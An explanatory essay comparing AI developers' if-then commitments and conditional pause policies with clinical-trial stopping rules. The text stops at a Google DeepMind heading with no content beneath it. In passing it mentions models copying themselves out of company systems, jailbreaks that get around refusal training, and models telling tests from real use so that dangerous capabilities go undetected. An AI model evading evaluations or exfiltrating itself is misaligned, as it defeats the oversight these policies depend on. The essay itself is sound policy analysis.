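# If-then and conditional pause commitments as stopping rules for AI scaling

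## What is an if-then commitment, and why was it proposed?

An if-then commitment is a promise to respond in a stated way if a stated condition arises. In AI policy, the promise usually comes from a company that builds large AI models, and the condition is usually that one of its models becomes capable of something dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, set out the standard form in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to add them.

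X is the trigger, called a capability threshold when it describes a level of dangerous ability in a model. The safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from the model, such as filters against misuse, monitoring, and protection of the model's files from theft. The delay is a pause, a temporary stop to training, internal use or release. A developer that publishes its thresholds and the safeguards each one requires has a safety framework. If-then commitments need not be voluntary, since Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) include regulations of this kind in their definition in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though the early examples were all company policies.

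Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model learns from data. Scaling, in the narrow sense, means training larger models with more data and computing power, which has tended to make them more capable. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, used the word more broadly in its founding text on the subject, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), to cover anything that raises capabilities beyond earlier levels, including better tools and prompting. Release means making a model available to people outside the company. Internal use means use by the company's own staff, which can begin well before release. A capability evaluation tests what a model could do if it were trying, which may be much more than it does in ordinary use.

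### A worked example

Karnofsky's example is chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make one, and even fewer of them would want to. He worries that a model could take the expert's place. A would-be terrorist could show it a photograph of a failed step, ask what went wrong, and try again. Karnofsky thought the best models of 2024 probably could not give this kind of help, and that it was hard to know whether later ones would.

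His trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is an AI model's ability to advise a malicious person so well that the person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his footnotes, he describes this person as probably having a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. He gives more than 10 percent as an example of a substantial chance.

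If a model can do that, the developer may release it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. Neither safeguard is much use alone. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts (jailbreaks) that get around the refusals, and anyone who has the weights can remove the refusal training. A developer that cannot provide both safeguards should not release the model or even keep it. In practice, Karnofsky notes, this probably means pausing development earlier, once there are warning signs. Otherwise the developer may end up with a model it has promised not to keep.

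The ideal test of whether a model had reached the threshold would be an experiment in which determined novices tried to build and release the weapon, all with the same basic equipment but only some with the model, and testers compared how many in each group succeeded. That experiment is too dangerous to run. A laboratory could substitute a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but this is slow and expensive, and most testing in 2024 used much less expensive methods, such as asking the model questions about biology. A model that fails these easier tasks will probably fail the harder one too, provided the testers got its best performance. Passing them is only weak evidence that the model has reached the threshold. Developers can leave a buffer by acting when the tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near, rather than waiting until it is clearly present.

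### Adding safeguards, withholding release, stopping training

A "pause" commitment can require a developer to add safeguards and carry on, to hold back a finished model, or to stop making more capable ones. People arguing about these policies often confuse the three.

METR distinguished between pausing deployment and pausing development in its own version of the bioweapons example. A developer that can prevent both misuse and theft of the weights can keep deploying the model, which will probably also be useful for medical research. A developer that cannot prevent misuse must not deploy the model, even internally, because METR counted use by the company's own staff as deployment. If the developer's security is too weak, withholding release does not solve the problem, because the weights can still be stolen. In that case, METR wanted the developer to protect its existing model as well as it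 can and build no more models with such abilities until its security is adequate.

So the response has to match the danger. Withholding release protects the public from misuse by customers, but it would do little about METR's other example, a model able to copy itself out of the company's computers. For some possible abilities, such as automating AI research, METR thought adequate safeguards might need scientific advances that nobody can schedule. A developer might then have to commit to an indefinite pause.

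### From the pause letter to if-then commitments

The idea took shape in the months after a much blunter request, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published on 22 March of that year. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wrote that labs were in an out-of-control race to build systems that not even their makers could understand or reliably control.

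The proposed pause covered only training, so GPT-4 could stay on sale, and the signatories said explicitly that they did not want a pause on AI development in general. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, with a government moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures, but no such pause followed.

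Seen as an if-then commitment, the letter treats any model stronger than GPT-4 as a trigger of sorts, but the trigger doesn't depend on a finding of danger. The signatories were also vague about when the pause would end. It would be some time after six months, with protocols that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

METR, which then went by the name ARC Evals, made the case for pausing on a condition instead. It published on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had adopted the first policy of this type. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the central pledge: to pause scaling, delay deployment or both whenever the company's ability to scale outstrips its ability to comply with its own safety procedures. METR wanted a good policy to cover five matters:

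- Limits: which observations would show that it is unsafe to continue.
- Protections: which safeguards the developer needs to contain catastrophic risks.
- Evaluation: how the developer will catch early warning signs in time.
- Response: whether the developer is prepared to pause if it cannot improve its safeguards quickly.
- Accountability: how outsiders can check all this, and how the developer can change the policy without rushing the change through.

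METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer this as a replacement for law. A month later, it edited the text because readers worried that the original seemed to present conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate global pause.

The name "if-then commitment" comes from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a consensus paper by 25 researchers that appeared in *Science* in May 2024. The researchers mainly wanted regulation that tightens automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relaxes if progress slows. Until such rules existed, they wanted companies to make if-then commitments, promptly stating which safety measures they would take if they found specific "red-line" capabilities, and they wanted outsiders to scrutinise these commitments. They also warned that tests can sometimes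 demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, so any decision that depends on a model not having crossed a red line needs a large safety margin.

By the time Karnofsky wrote his primer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks, and sixteen companies had announced plans to have one by early 2025. In his account, companies would experiment and prototype for a year or two, and formal standards and outside audits would follow. Regulators could then adopt what had proved practical, and he could imagine that happening within about two years. He conceded that the method suits a small number of discrete, preventable catastrophes but is a poor fit for harm that builds up over many small incidents.

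### Pause now, or pause on a condition?

Oddly, some leading advocates of conditional pauses largely agreed with their opponents about the danger. Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023), "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now", and put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with human ones) at between 10 and 90 percent if such AI arrives soon. Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the design, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that pausing immediately would be the safest course in an ideal world. He guessed that very good policies might cut the risk tenfold, and granted that critics could fairly refuse to call a remaining 1 percent chance of extinction "responsible".

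They doubted that anyone could get the pause they would have liked. Karnofsky in particular feared a partial pause, such as a temporary ban on large training runs that let chips and algorithms keep improving. When the ban ended, progress might be much faster than if nobody had paused.

A conditional pause is easier to agree to than an unconditional one because people can sign it without settling how likely the danger is. Someone who finds the risks far-fetched expects to do little more than some testing, while someone who expects the risks within a couple of years thinks the same text will soon require a pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, added in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that companies and governments give up possible future value more readily than value they already hold. He also argued that anyone who wants a pause rather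 than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and might as well campaign to have that condition written into the policy.

The commitment also gives safeguard work a deadline. A company that expects to reach a threshold by a certain date knows when it needs jailbreak-resistant restrictions and better security, and can hire accordingly. Anthropic reported, in a passage Karnofsky quotes, that several of its teams had to greatly increase hiring for this reason. If the work falls behind, scaling stops, and Hubinger hoped that the company would then move resources from scaling to the missing research. This may be the most persuasive argument for the commitment, because the deadline does some good even if a pause never happens, as long as the developer believes that missing the deadline would trigger one.

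Hubinger's and Karnofsky's arguments warrant some skepticism because both had ties to AI companies. Hubinger worked for Anthropic, and Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to its president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, and he defends that decision at length in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025).

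Those who wanted to stop at once replied that a conditional pause lets a developer keep scaling until its models are on the verge of being dangerous, and trusts the developer to recognize that point. Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, objected first to the burden of proof. Under these policies, development continues until testers show that a model already has dangerous capabilities, whereas in other high-risk industries the company must show beforehand that its plans are safe. Miotti argued that when the risk is extinction, waiting for proof of danger defeats the purpose. Testers would also need a complete list of dangerous abilities and scenarios, which nobody has, and even if they found a dangerous model, nobody had safeguards that would provably make it safe. Miotti wanted a global cap of 10^24 operations on the computing power used in training, roughly the scale of ChatGPT. Companies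 building large models below the cap would have to provide positive evidence of safety.

The "response" component in METR's list covers what a company will do when it finds a dangerous model, which answers Miotti's complaint that these policies need not specify this. The objection about the edge is harder to answer. A commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* argued that conditional policies assume that near-term scaling carries only trivial risk, and that there is a substantial period in which models trigger the tests but do not yet threaten human survival. The commenter thought the next generation of models was probably fine, but did not trust anyone's intuition enough to put the risk below 1 percent for each tenfold increase in computing power, and a 1 percent risk to eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths.

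A conditional pause works only if that warning period exists and is long enough. The gap between the alarm and the danger must be larger than the progress a developer can make between one round of tests and the next, plus a margin for what the tests miss. Christiano thought the chance that Anthropic's first threshold would be triggered before an irreversible catastrophe was well over 90 percent. Hubinger believed that testers could measure capabilities reliably if they fine-tuned the model and did the engineering carefully, though he admitted that nobody yet knew how to test whether a model would choose to do harm. Later evidence on measurement has favoured the critics. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

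One partial answer to the burden-of-proof objection is to reverse the trigger, so that safeguards apply unless tests can rule out the dangerous capability. Something like this happened in 2025. According to the same report, several companies released new models with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. But the companies chose the mildest response available, and they did so at release, when the models already existed.

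## How does a stopping rule work in a clinical trial?

A stopping rule, fixed before a clinical trial begins, sets out which results will halt the trial or block a higher dose. Medical researchers have used such rules since at least the 1970s. The sponsor, usually the company developing the drug, writes the rule into the protocol, the trial's master plan. Small early trials need rules for when to raise the dose, and large later trials need them for when the results so far justify ending early.

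### Raising the dose: the 3+3 design

Phase I trials often test a drug in people for the first time. Cancer researchers usually run these trials on patients for whom other treatments have failed. They look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate, assuming that a more toxic dose is also more effective against the tumour. They start with a low dose and raise it until too many dose-limiting toxicities occur. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* (Jaki, Clive and Weir, 2013) defines a dose-limiting toxicity as a serious adverse event that impairs usual activities and requires treatment.

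That definition is too loose to apply to individual patients, so investigators list the specific events that count. In *A Phase I study of pazopanib in combination with gemcitabine*, a trial of two cancer drugs, the list included a platelet count below 25,000, a doubling of serum creatinine (a sign of kidney trouble) and a treatment delay of more than three weeks. Only events in the first cycle of treatment counted. This limit lets investigators decide on the next dose within weeks, but it misses harm that appears late or builds up slowly, a weakness that Jaki and colleagues find in all the designs then in use.

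The 3+3 design goes back to a pharmacology course held in Brussels in 1972. In its basic form it works like this:

1. Investigators treat three patients at the starting dose, one at a time, at least seven days apart.
2. If none of the three has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three patients get the next dose up.
3. If two or three of them have one, the trial stops.
4. If exactly one has one, three more patients get the same dose. If all three of these escape, the dose goes up. Otherwise the trial stops.

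The maximum tolerated dose is then either the dose at which the trial stopped or the one below it.

How good is this rule at stopping a trial that ought to stop? Suppose every patient at a given dose has the same probability p of a dose-limiting toxicity, independently of the others. All three patients escape with probability (1−p)³. Exactly one of the three suffers with probability 3p(1−p)², where the 3 appears because it could be any of them, and the dose then goes up only if the next three all escape, which has probability (1−p)³ again. So the chance of moving to the next dose is

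(1−p)³ + 3p(1−p)² × (1−p)³

| True toxicity rate | Passes with 0 of 3 | Passes with 1 of 6 | Total chance of moving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 12% | 97% |
| 10% | 73% | 18% | 91% |
| 30% | 34% | 15% | 49% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 5% | 17% |
| 70% | 3% | 0.5% | 3% |

*A phase I study of pazopanib in combination with escalating doses* of radioactive iodine gives these chances for its own trial as over 95 percent at a 5 percent toxicity rate and under 5 percent at a 70 percent rate, which agrees with the formula.

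The rule works well for doses that are nearly harmless or very toxic, which are the easy cases. If investigators would accept a 25 percent risk, a dose with a 30 percent risk is slightly too toxic, but they go past it about half the time. They go past a dose that seriously harms half of all patients about one time in six. About one trial in eleven stops at a dose that harms only one patient in ten.

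Passing a test in three or six patients is poor evidence that a dose is safe. In a worked example, *AplusB*, a paper on software for planning such trials, gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the toxicity rate of 0 to 71 percent after no toxicities in three patients, and 0.4 to 64 percent after one in six. Much of the protection comes from the low starting dose, the wait between patients, and dose increases that traditionally shrink from a doubling to a third. Each new dose is also tested separately, so a drug that harms half the patients at two successive doses passes both tests only about 3 percent of the time. But when the first test misses the harm, more patients are exposed to it at the second dose.

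Statisticians have better methods than the 3+3. One, the continual reassessment method, updates an estimate of the whole relationship between dose and toxicity after each patient or group, rather than using only the results at the current dose. Jaki and colleagues cite a finding that Bayesian designs like this treat 55 percent of patients at the best dose, against 35 percent for the 3+3. Yet investigators used the 3+3 in 96.7 percent of the phase I cancer trials published in 2007 and 2008. Jaki and colleagues suspect that simplicity may be the only reason. That reason has some merit, since a team can apply the 3+3 without a statistician, and a decision to stop is harder to dispute when everyone understands the rule behind it.

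### Looking at the results early

Later trials compare hundreds or thousands of patients on the drug with others on a placebo or an existing treatment. An interim look is a planned examination of the data while the trial is still running. Stopping early gets an effective drug to other patients sooner, or spares people a useless one. PARADIGM-HF, a heart failure trial, had three such looks and ended after the third, when the new drug's advantage crossed a boundary set beforehand. *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019), from the US drug regulator, the FDA, estimates that one look at the halfway point, with a commonly used boundary, makes a trial of an effective drug about 15 percent smaller on average.

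Each look at the data is another chance for a false alarm. Statisticians express the difference between the groups as a number, z, which measures how far the result lies from zero relative to the noise in the data. If the drug does nothing, z lands beyond 1.96 in either direction 5 percent of the time, and researchers conventionally accept that rate of false alarms. If they test five times as the data come in and stop the first time z passes 1.96 in either direction, the rate rises to about 14 percent, nearly three times what they meant to accept. It would be 23 percent (1 − 0.95⁵) if the tests were independent, but each look includes all the patients from the looks before it. In simulations reported in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, the false alarm rate was above 8 percent with two looks and above 11 percent with four.

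Requiring stronger evidence at each look brings the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial back down to 5 percent. Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977 using the same threshold at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 a threshold that starts very high and falls as the data accumulate. With five equally spaced looks, their threshold at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k).

| Look | Share of data | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
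|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 40% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 60% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 100% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

Chance alone would produce a z as extreme as 4.56 about five times in a million, so an O'Brien-Fleming trial almost never stops at the first look. In return, its final test is hardly stricter than if nobody had looked early. Pocock's boundary makes early stopping much easier but the final test stricter, so a trial that finishes with a z of 2.2 fails, although it would have passed under O'Brien-Fleming.

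The choice of boundary can determine whether a trial continues. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* contains a reanalysis of a finished trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, using both O'Brien-Fleming and Pocock boundaries. The reanalysis also uses futility boundaries, which are for stopping a trial that has become unlikely to show a benefit. Two-thirds of the way through, the hazard ratio (the rate at which patients on one treatment got worse or died, relative to the other) was 0.87 under the O'Brien-Fleming plan. This was just below the futility limit of 0.88, so the trial would have continued. Under the Pocock plan, the ratio was nearly the same, at 0.88, but the limit was 0.85, so the trial would have stopped.

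Both boundaries require the statisticians to know the number and timing of the looks in advance, which is awkward when patients enrol slowly or a meeting has to move. Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this in 1983 with alpha spending. Alpha is the total chance of a false alarm, here 5 percent. Before the trial, the researchers choose a function that sets how much alpha they may have used by the time a given share of the data is in. At each look, they calculate the threshold from the alpha that has become available since the last one. Halfway through, a trial has used about 0.3 of its 5 percentage points with a function modelled on O'Brien-Fleming, and about 3.1 with one modelled on Pocock. The researchers can then move the looks, provided the results are not the reason for moving them. The FDA warns, for example, against bringing the next look forward because the current result is close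 to the boundary.

All these boundaries guard against one mistake, declaring a useless drug effective, so they are very hard to cross early on. Safety rules are often plain counts with a much lower threshold, because it would be wrong to wait for a z of 4.56 before reacting to deaths. *Final report on North Central Cancer Treatment Group N0877 (alliance)* describes a brain cancer trial whose safety rule was triggered if very severe side effects, at least possibly related to treatment, occurred in 3 of the first 20 patients, or in 15 percent of patients at any time after that. Reaching either threshold led to a review of the data rather than an automatic stop, and the study team then had to decide whether to suspend enrolment, change the dose, keep watching or close the trial.

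### Who applies the rule?

In many large trials, the sponsor gives the interim results to a data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts who recommend whether the trial should continue, change or stop. The committee works under a charter. Advarra, which sells services to trial sponsors, lists the charter's usual contents in *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026): membership, quorum, meeting frequency, report format and standard wording for recommendations.

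The sponsor's own staff normally should not see the results by treatment group. The FDA wants the people who prepare the interim analysis to work physically apart from those who run the trial, and it wants the committee to leave out the details when it reports back. One reason is that a doctor who hears that the early results look poor may try less hard to keep patients enrolled, and no later analysis can make up for the missing data.

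The committee only advises the sponsor, which convenes it and makes the decision. American sponsors usually do not need to have a committee. Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) notes that FDA regulations require one only for emergency research on patients who cannot give consent.

Unlike the committee, the regulator (the FDA) can put a trial on clinical hold, an order that prevents a trial from starting or suspends one already running. It can do this if, for example, the trial exposes participants to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury. During a full hold, the sponsor may not enrol new patients and must take existing ones off the drug unless the FDA allows them to stay on it for their own safety. To resume the trial, the sponsor has to answer the FDA's objections and wait for its permission. Otherwise, the FDA mostly stays out of planned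 interim decisions, and it leaves the minutes of the committee's closed sessions confidential until the trial is over unless patients' safety is at risk.

Sponsors can also decide beforehand how strictly a boundary will bind them. Futility boundaries are often advisory, so the committee may weigh everything it knows and let the trial continue. If the sponsor makes them binding, the trial can use a slightly easier test of whether the drug works, because a useless drug that must stop at the futility boundary has fewer chances to succeed by luck. If the sponsor then continues past the boundary anyway, the FDA will probably treat the trial as having failed to show that the drug works, whatever the final result. Nobody has to force the sponsor to stop, because it was running the trial to get evidence that the regulator would accept and continuing no longer serves that purpose.

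### Changing the rule halfway

Sponsors can amend a protocol during a trial. In the United States, a sponsor must submit a significant amendment to the FDA and get approval from an ethics board before acting on it. The sponsor may act at once, however, to remove an immediate hazard to participants. In Europe, a substantial amendment needs authorisation before it takes effect.

Whether statisticians trust an amendment depends largely on what data the sponsor had seen before making it. Suppose a new study elsewhere shows that a different outcome matters more, and the sponsor, still blind to which group is doing better, switches to it. The FDA will often accept this, because the new information is unrelated to chance variation in the trial's own data. Now suppose the sponsor has seen unblinded results, broken down by treatment, and knows that the drug is failing overall but seems to help women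 over 60. Restricting the analysis to them may be a sincere response to the evidence, but it may also pick out a subgroup that chance happened to favour. The final test will then produce false alarms more often than its nominal rate, even if the sponsor acted in good faith. Nobody can calculate how much more often, because nobody wrote down which other changes the sponsor would have considered. The FDA strongly discourages sponsors from making such changes without consulting it first, unless waiting would endanger patients.

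It is difficult to find out how often trials depart from their stopping rules, because many don't publish one. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* for futility found that 58 percent had not formally specified a stopping rule or criterion, and that in 12 percent the decisive analysis was unplanned. *A systematic review of the reporting of Data Monitoring Committees' roles* found that 22 of 32 paediatric trials that ended early stated no predefined guideline. *An Investigation of the Shortcomings of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* examined 68 reports of trials designed around interim analyses, and about a third omitted the stopping boundaries. Some of these trials will have had a rule in an unpublished protocol, so the figures reflect poor reporting as well as poor planning. They also don't show how many trials crossed a boundary and continued, which is the most worrying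 case.

### Rennes, January 2016

BIA 10-2474 was an experimental drug from the Portuguese company Bial, meant mainly for nerve pain. Biotrial, a contractor in Rennes, France, was testing it on healthy volunteers. According to *French drug trial had three major failings, says initial report* (Hawkes, 2016), one volunteer who had received the drug on 7 January went into hospital on the evening of 10 January. The next morning, Biotrial gave the drug to the other volunteers.

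Biotrial halted the trial that afternoon. The first volunteer died, and five others went to hospital. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Pas de cause identifiée mais trois manquements majeurs* (2016) reported that the company had given the others their next dose without telling them about the first man's illness, so they could not properly consent to it, and that the French medicines agency heard of the case only on 14 January.

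France's social affairs inspectorate, IGAS (2016), did not fault the conditions under which the authorities had authorised this trial's protocol. It criticised Biotrial for not keeping itself adequately informed, on the morning of 11 January, about the man in hospital. Biotrial had therefore not given itself the means to decide whether the trial should go on, in the inspectors' words as given in Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Essai clinique trois manquements majeurs*. A rule that halts dosing after a serious reaction is of little use unless someone checks with the hospital how serious the reaction is.

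It is less clear that a faster stop would have saved the others, who had already taken the drug. *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), written for the medicines agency ANSM, found that the drug's effect on its target enzyme persisted after 72 hours, when the drug had almost vanished from the blood. The drug was also at least ten times as potent in people as the animal studies had implied. The effect of such a drug continues after dosing stops, and investigators may already have given too much by the time the first symptom appears.

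European regulators had issued guidance on such trials in 2007, after a London trial of the antibody TGN1412 in which, as *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* recounts, six volunteers received the drug simultaneously and all became critically ill. No stopping rule could have helped the sixth volunteer, because there was no moment at which to apply it. After Rennes, the European Medicines Agency revised the guidance. The 2017 version, EMA's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks*, took effect in February 2018, and it is much more specific about stopping:

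- The protocol should contain unambiguous rules that lead to an immediate stop in dosing, and should state whether each stop is final or temporary.
- In healthy volunteers, one serious adverse reaction in one person is enough, as are severe but non-serious reactions in two people in the same group. A reaction counts if it is even possibly related to the drug.
- One person should normally receive each new dose before the rest of the group, with a waiting period and a review of the data in between.
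- Investigators may not repeat a dose that has met a stopping rule for dose escalation.
- Any committee that reviews safety must put its conclusions in writing before the trial moves on.

Stopping is deliberately easier than restarting. A sponsor may restart without a substantial amendment only if the review's conclusion falls fully within conditions already set out in the protocol. A protocol can allow for a longer review between doses, but shortening the review always requires an amendment. After a severe or serious reaction, the sponsor should tell investigators and participants as soon as possible, and before anyone takes the next planned dose.

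## What did AI developers say would make them stop?

By the end of 2025, twelve AI developers had published safety frameworks. The frameworks share a vocabulary of thresholds and safeguards, but they differ a good deal in what the developer would stop. Some developers promised to stop training, some mostly to withhold a model from release, and some left themselves a choice, in one case by putting "or" between the options.

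### Anthropic

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. In September 2023, it placed its existing models at level 2 and described level 3, or ASL-3, in detail. Under this first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) would apply ASL-3 safeguards to a model if either of these was true:

- Access to the model substantially increased the risk that someone would deliberately cause a catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already made possible. By a catastrophe, Anthropic meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
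- The model succeeded at half of a list of tasks that tested for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

An ability counted even if bringing it out took further training or better tools, provided this cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Refusal training therefore did not lower a model's level, since removing it would almost certainly cost less than that.

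Anthropic considered its pledge to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Under the rest of the document, weak security would stop the company from training an ASL-3 model, but weak protection against misuse would stop only the model's use. Before training, Anthropic needed security good enough that terrorists and criminals would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that a state could do so only at significant expense. Before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff, it had to withstand world-class experts spending dozens of hours on each dangerous topic trying to get seriously harmful help from it.

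Anthropic would run its tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute measures how much computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved, so a doubling in efficiency counts the same as a doubling in chips. The tests were meant to detect warning signs at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger began. A model just below that point could grow fourfold before the next test. That would take it to two-thirds of the dangerous level and leave room for another 1.5-fold increase while the testers worked.

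If a test tripped and the security was not ready, training had to pause at once. What came next depended on what the company found:

- If the alarm was false, Anthropic would write new tests and amend the policy, with its board's approval, before resuming.
- If the model was close to the threshold, training would not resume until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put its security measures in place.
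- If the model was already past the threshold, the company would lock down the weights immediately, and a group including the chief executive would decide whether to delete them.
- If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, it would take no new customers for that model and would check existing uses for emergencies.

Anthropic also undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The procedure is unusually complete, but its calculations are valid only if the testers know roughly where the danger begins. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its policy updates that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. Some tests in the first year also lacked basic methods for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by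 step, and the last round was three days late.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the first policy in October 2024. It changed the weapons threshold to the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. It turned the self-copying threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing rather than stricter safeguards. It replaced that threshold with one for AI research, which a model would reach if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or dramatically sped up progress.

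The company quantified "dramatically". It estimated that between 2018 and 2024, computing power for the largest models grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8, and improvements after training contributed perhaps another 3, which multiply to about 35-fold a year. The trigger was two years of such progress in one year, or roughly 1,000-fold (35²).

Version 2.0 also moved the burden of proof by requiring Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold, rather than wait for the model to trigger a prespecified test. If it could not make that case, Anthropic committed to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". This rule-out standard reverses the trigger, which partly answers Miotti's objection. Anthropic expected that there might be a substantial period when it could not rule out the risk, even though a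 model was not demonstrably close to a threshold.

The response, however, became gentler. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could approve faster or simpler substitutes that gave the same assurance, such as having a weaker model answer questions in the dangerous field. If no substitute was adequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. The company thought this would rarely be necessary.

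Anthropic's 2024 policy kept the promise to pause training but narrowed it. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would pause a training run that set off an alarm unless the required security was ready. Under the 2024 policy, it would first look for a substitute safeguard, and it would hold off only on training models at least as capable as the one that needed ASL-3 security. If it found itself training such a model, it would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". A footnote adds that this security alone was enough to continue training, whatever the state of the misuse safeguards.

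Anthropic changed one trigger for full testing from three months of accumulated improvements to six, and kept the other, a fourfold increase in effective compute. It said the shorter interval had made its teams test often rather than well. That is plausible, though a longer interval also lets a model improve more between tests.

Two small revisions followed in 2025. Version 2.1 added higher thresholds, including one for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. Anthropic had not yet worked out the safeguards for these thresholds, but promised to describe them before training or deploying any model that reached the thresholds. Version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), took effect on 14 May, the month in which the company first activated ASL-3. It no longer required ASL-3 security to withstand theft by employees who had, or could request, access to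 the systems that process the weights. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite that dropped the pause pledge, replaced all these versions in February 2026, and Anthropic had reached version 3.3 by May.

### OpenAI

In December 2023, OpenAI published its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which graded risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act autonomously. Each model got two grades in each area, one without safeguards and one with them. OpenAI would release only models graded medium or below with safeguards, and only models graded high or below with safeguards "can be developed further".

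OpenAI's rule was stricter than it looks. A forecast was enough to trigger it, even before the dangerous model existed. OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that a model with critical abilities would not start critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to. In a worked example, OpenAI's testers discover a better way of prompting and now project that the next model will reach critical risk in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI stops training that model until it has safeguards that lower the grade to high and outside auditors confirm this, if it can find qualified ones. Work that makes the model safer could continue throughout.

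Other details made OpenAI's commitment looser. Restricting a model to trusted customers could count as a safeguard, so a rule against release might still allow a limited one. The chief executive, or someone he chose, made the decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations and was to treat pausing as a last resort. OpenAI stated that the group could not "filibuster", so leadership could decide without it. The board could overrule the leadership.

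OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the beta in April 2025. The company dropped the two lower grades and stopped handling persuasion under the framework. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. High now meant a significant increase in an existing danger. A model with High capability could not go on release without sufficient safeguards, and OpenAI had to protect it from theft while developing it, but training could go on. Critical meant a danger of a new kind, and a model would reach it in any of these ways:

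- In biology, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could itself run the full process of making a biological threat with laboratory equipment and no human help.
- In cybersecurity, it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.
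- In AI research, it was a superhuman research scientist, or it had cut the time for a generational improvement in models to a fifth of what this took in 2024, and kept that up for several months.

The last of these measures registers an acceleration only after it has been under way for months, and OpenAI itself called the measure a lagging indicator. It also seems a much higher bar than the one in the beta, whose example of critical ability in AI research was a model that could find and confirm, by itself, a way to make computing twice as efficient.

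At every Critical threshold, OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. The sensible reading is that OpenAI must also build those safeguards before continuing, since the framework elsewhere requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, although the quoted words only require it to specify them. But nobody outside the company could check it against a standard that did not yet exist. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, likewise complained that OpenAI had yet to figure out its response to Critical capabilities. The missing standard makes the halt harder to lift at first, because no existing safeguard can meet it, but it also leaves OpenAI free to decide later what will.

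Under the beta, OpenAI was to test its models at every doubling of effective compute. OpenAI later replaced that rule, saying it would test every frontier model it planned to release and any internal agent that substantially advanced the state of the art. It would test a model partway through development only if its forecasts suggested a severe risk before release. The company has since written a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

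### Google DeepMind

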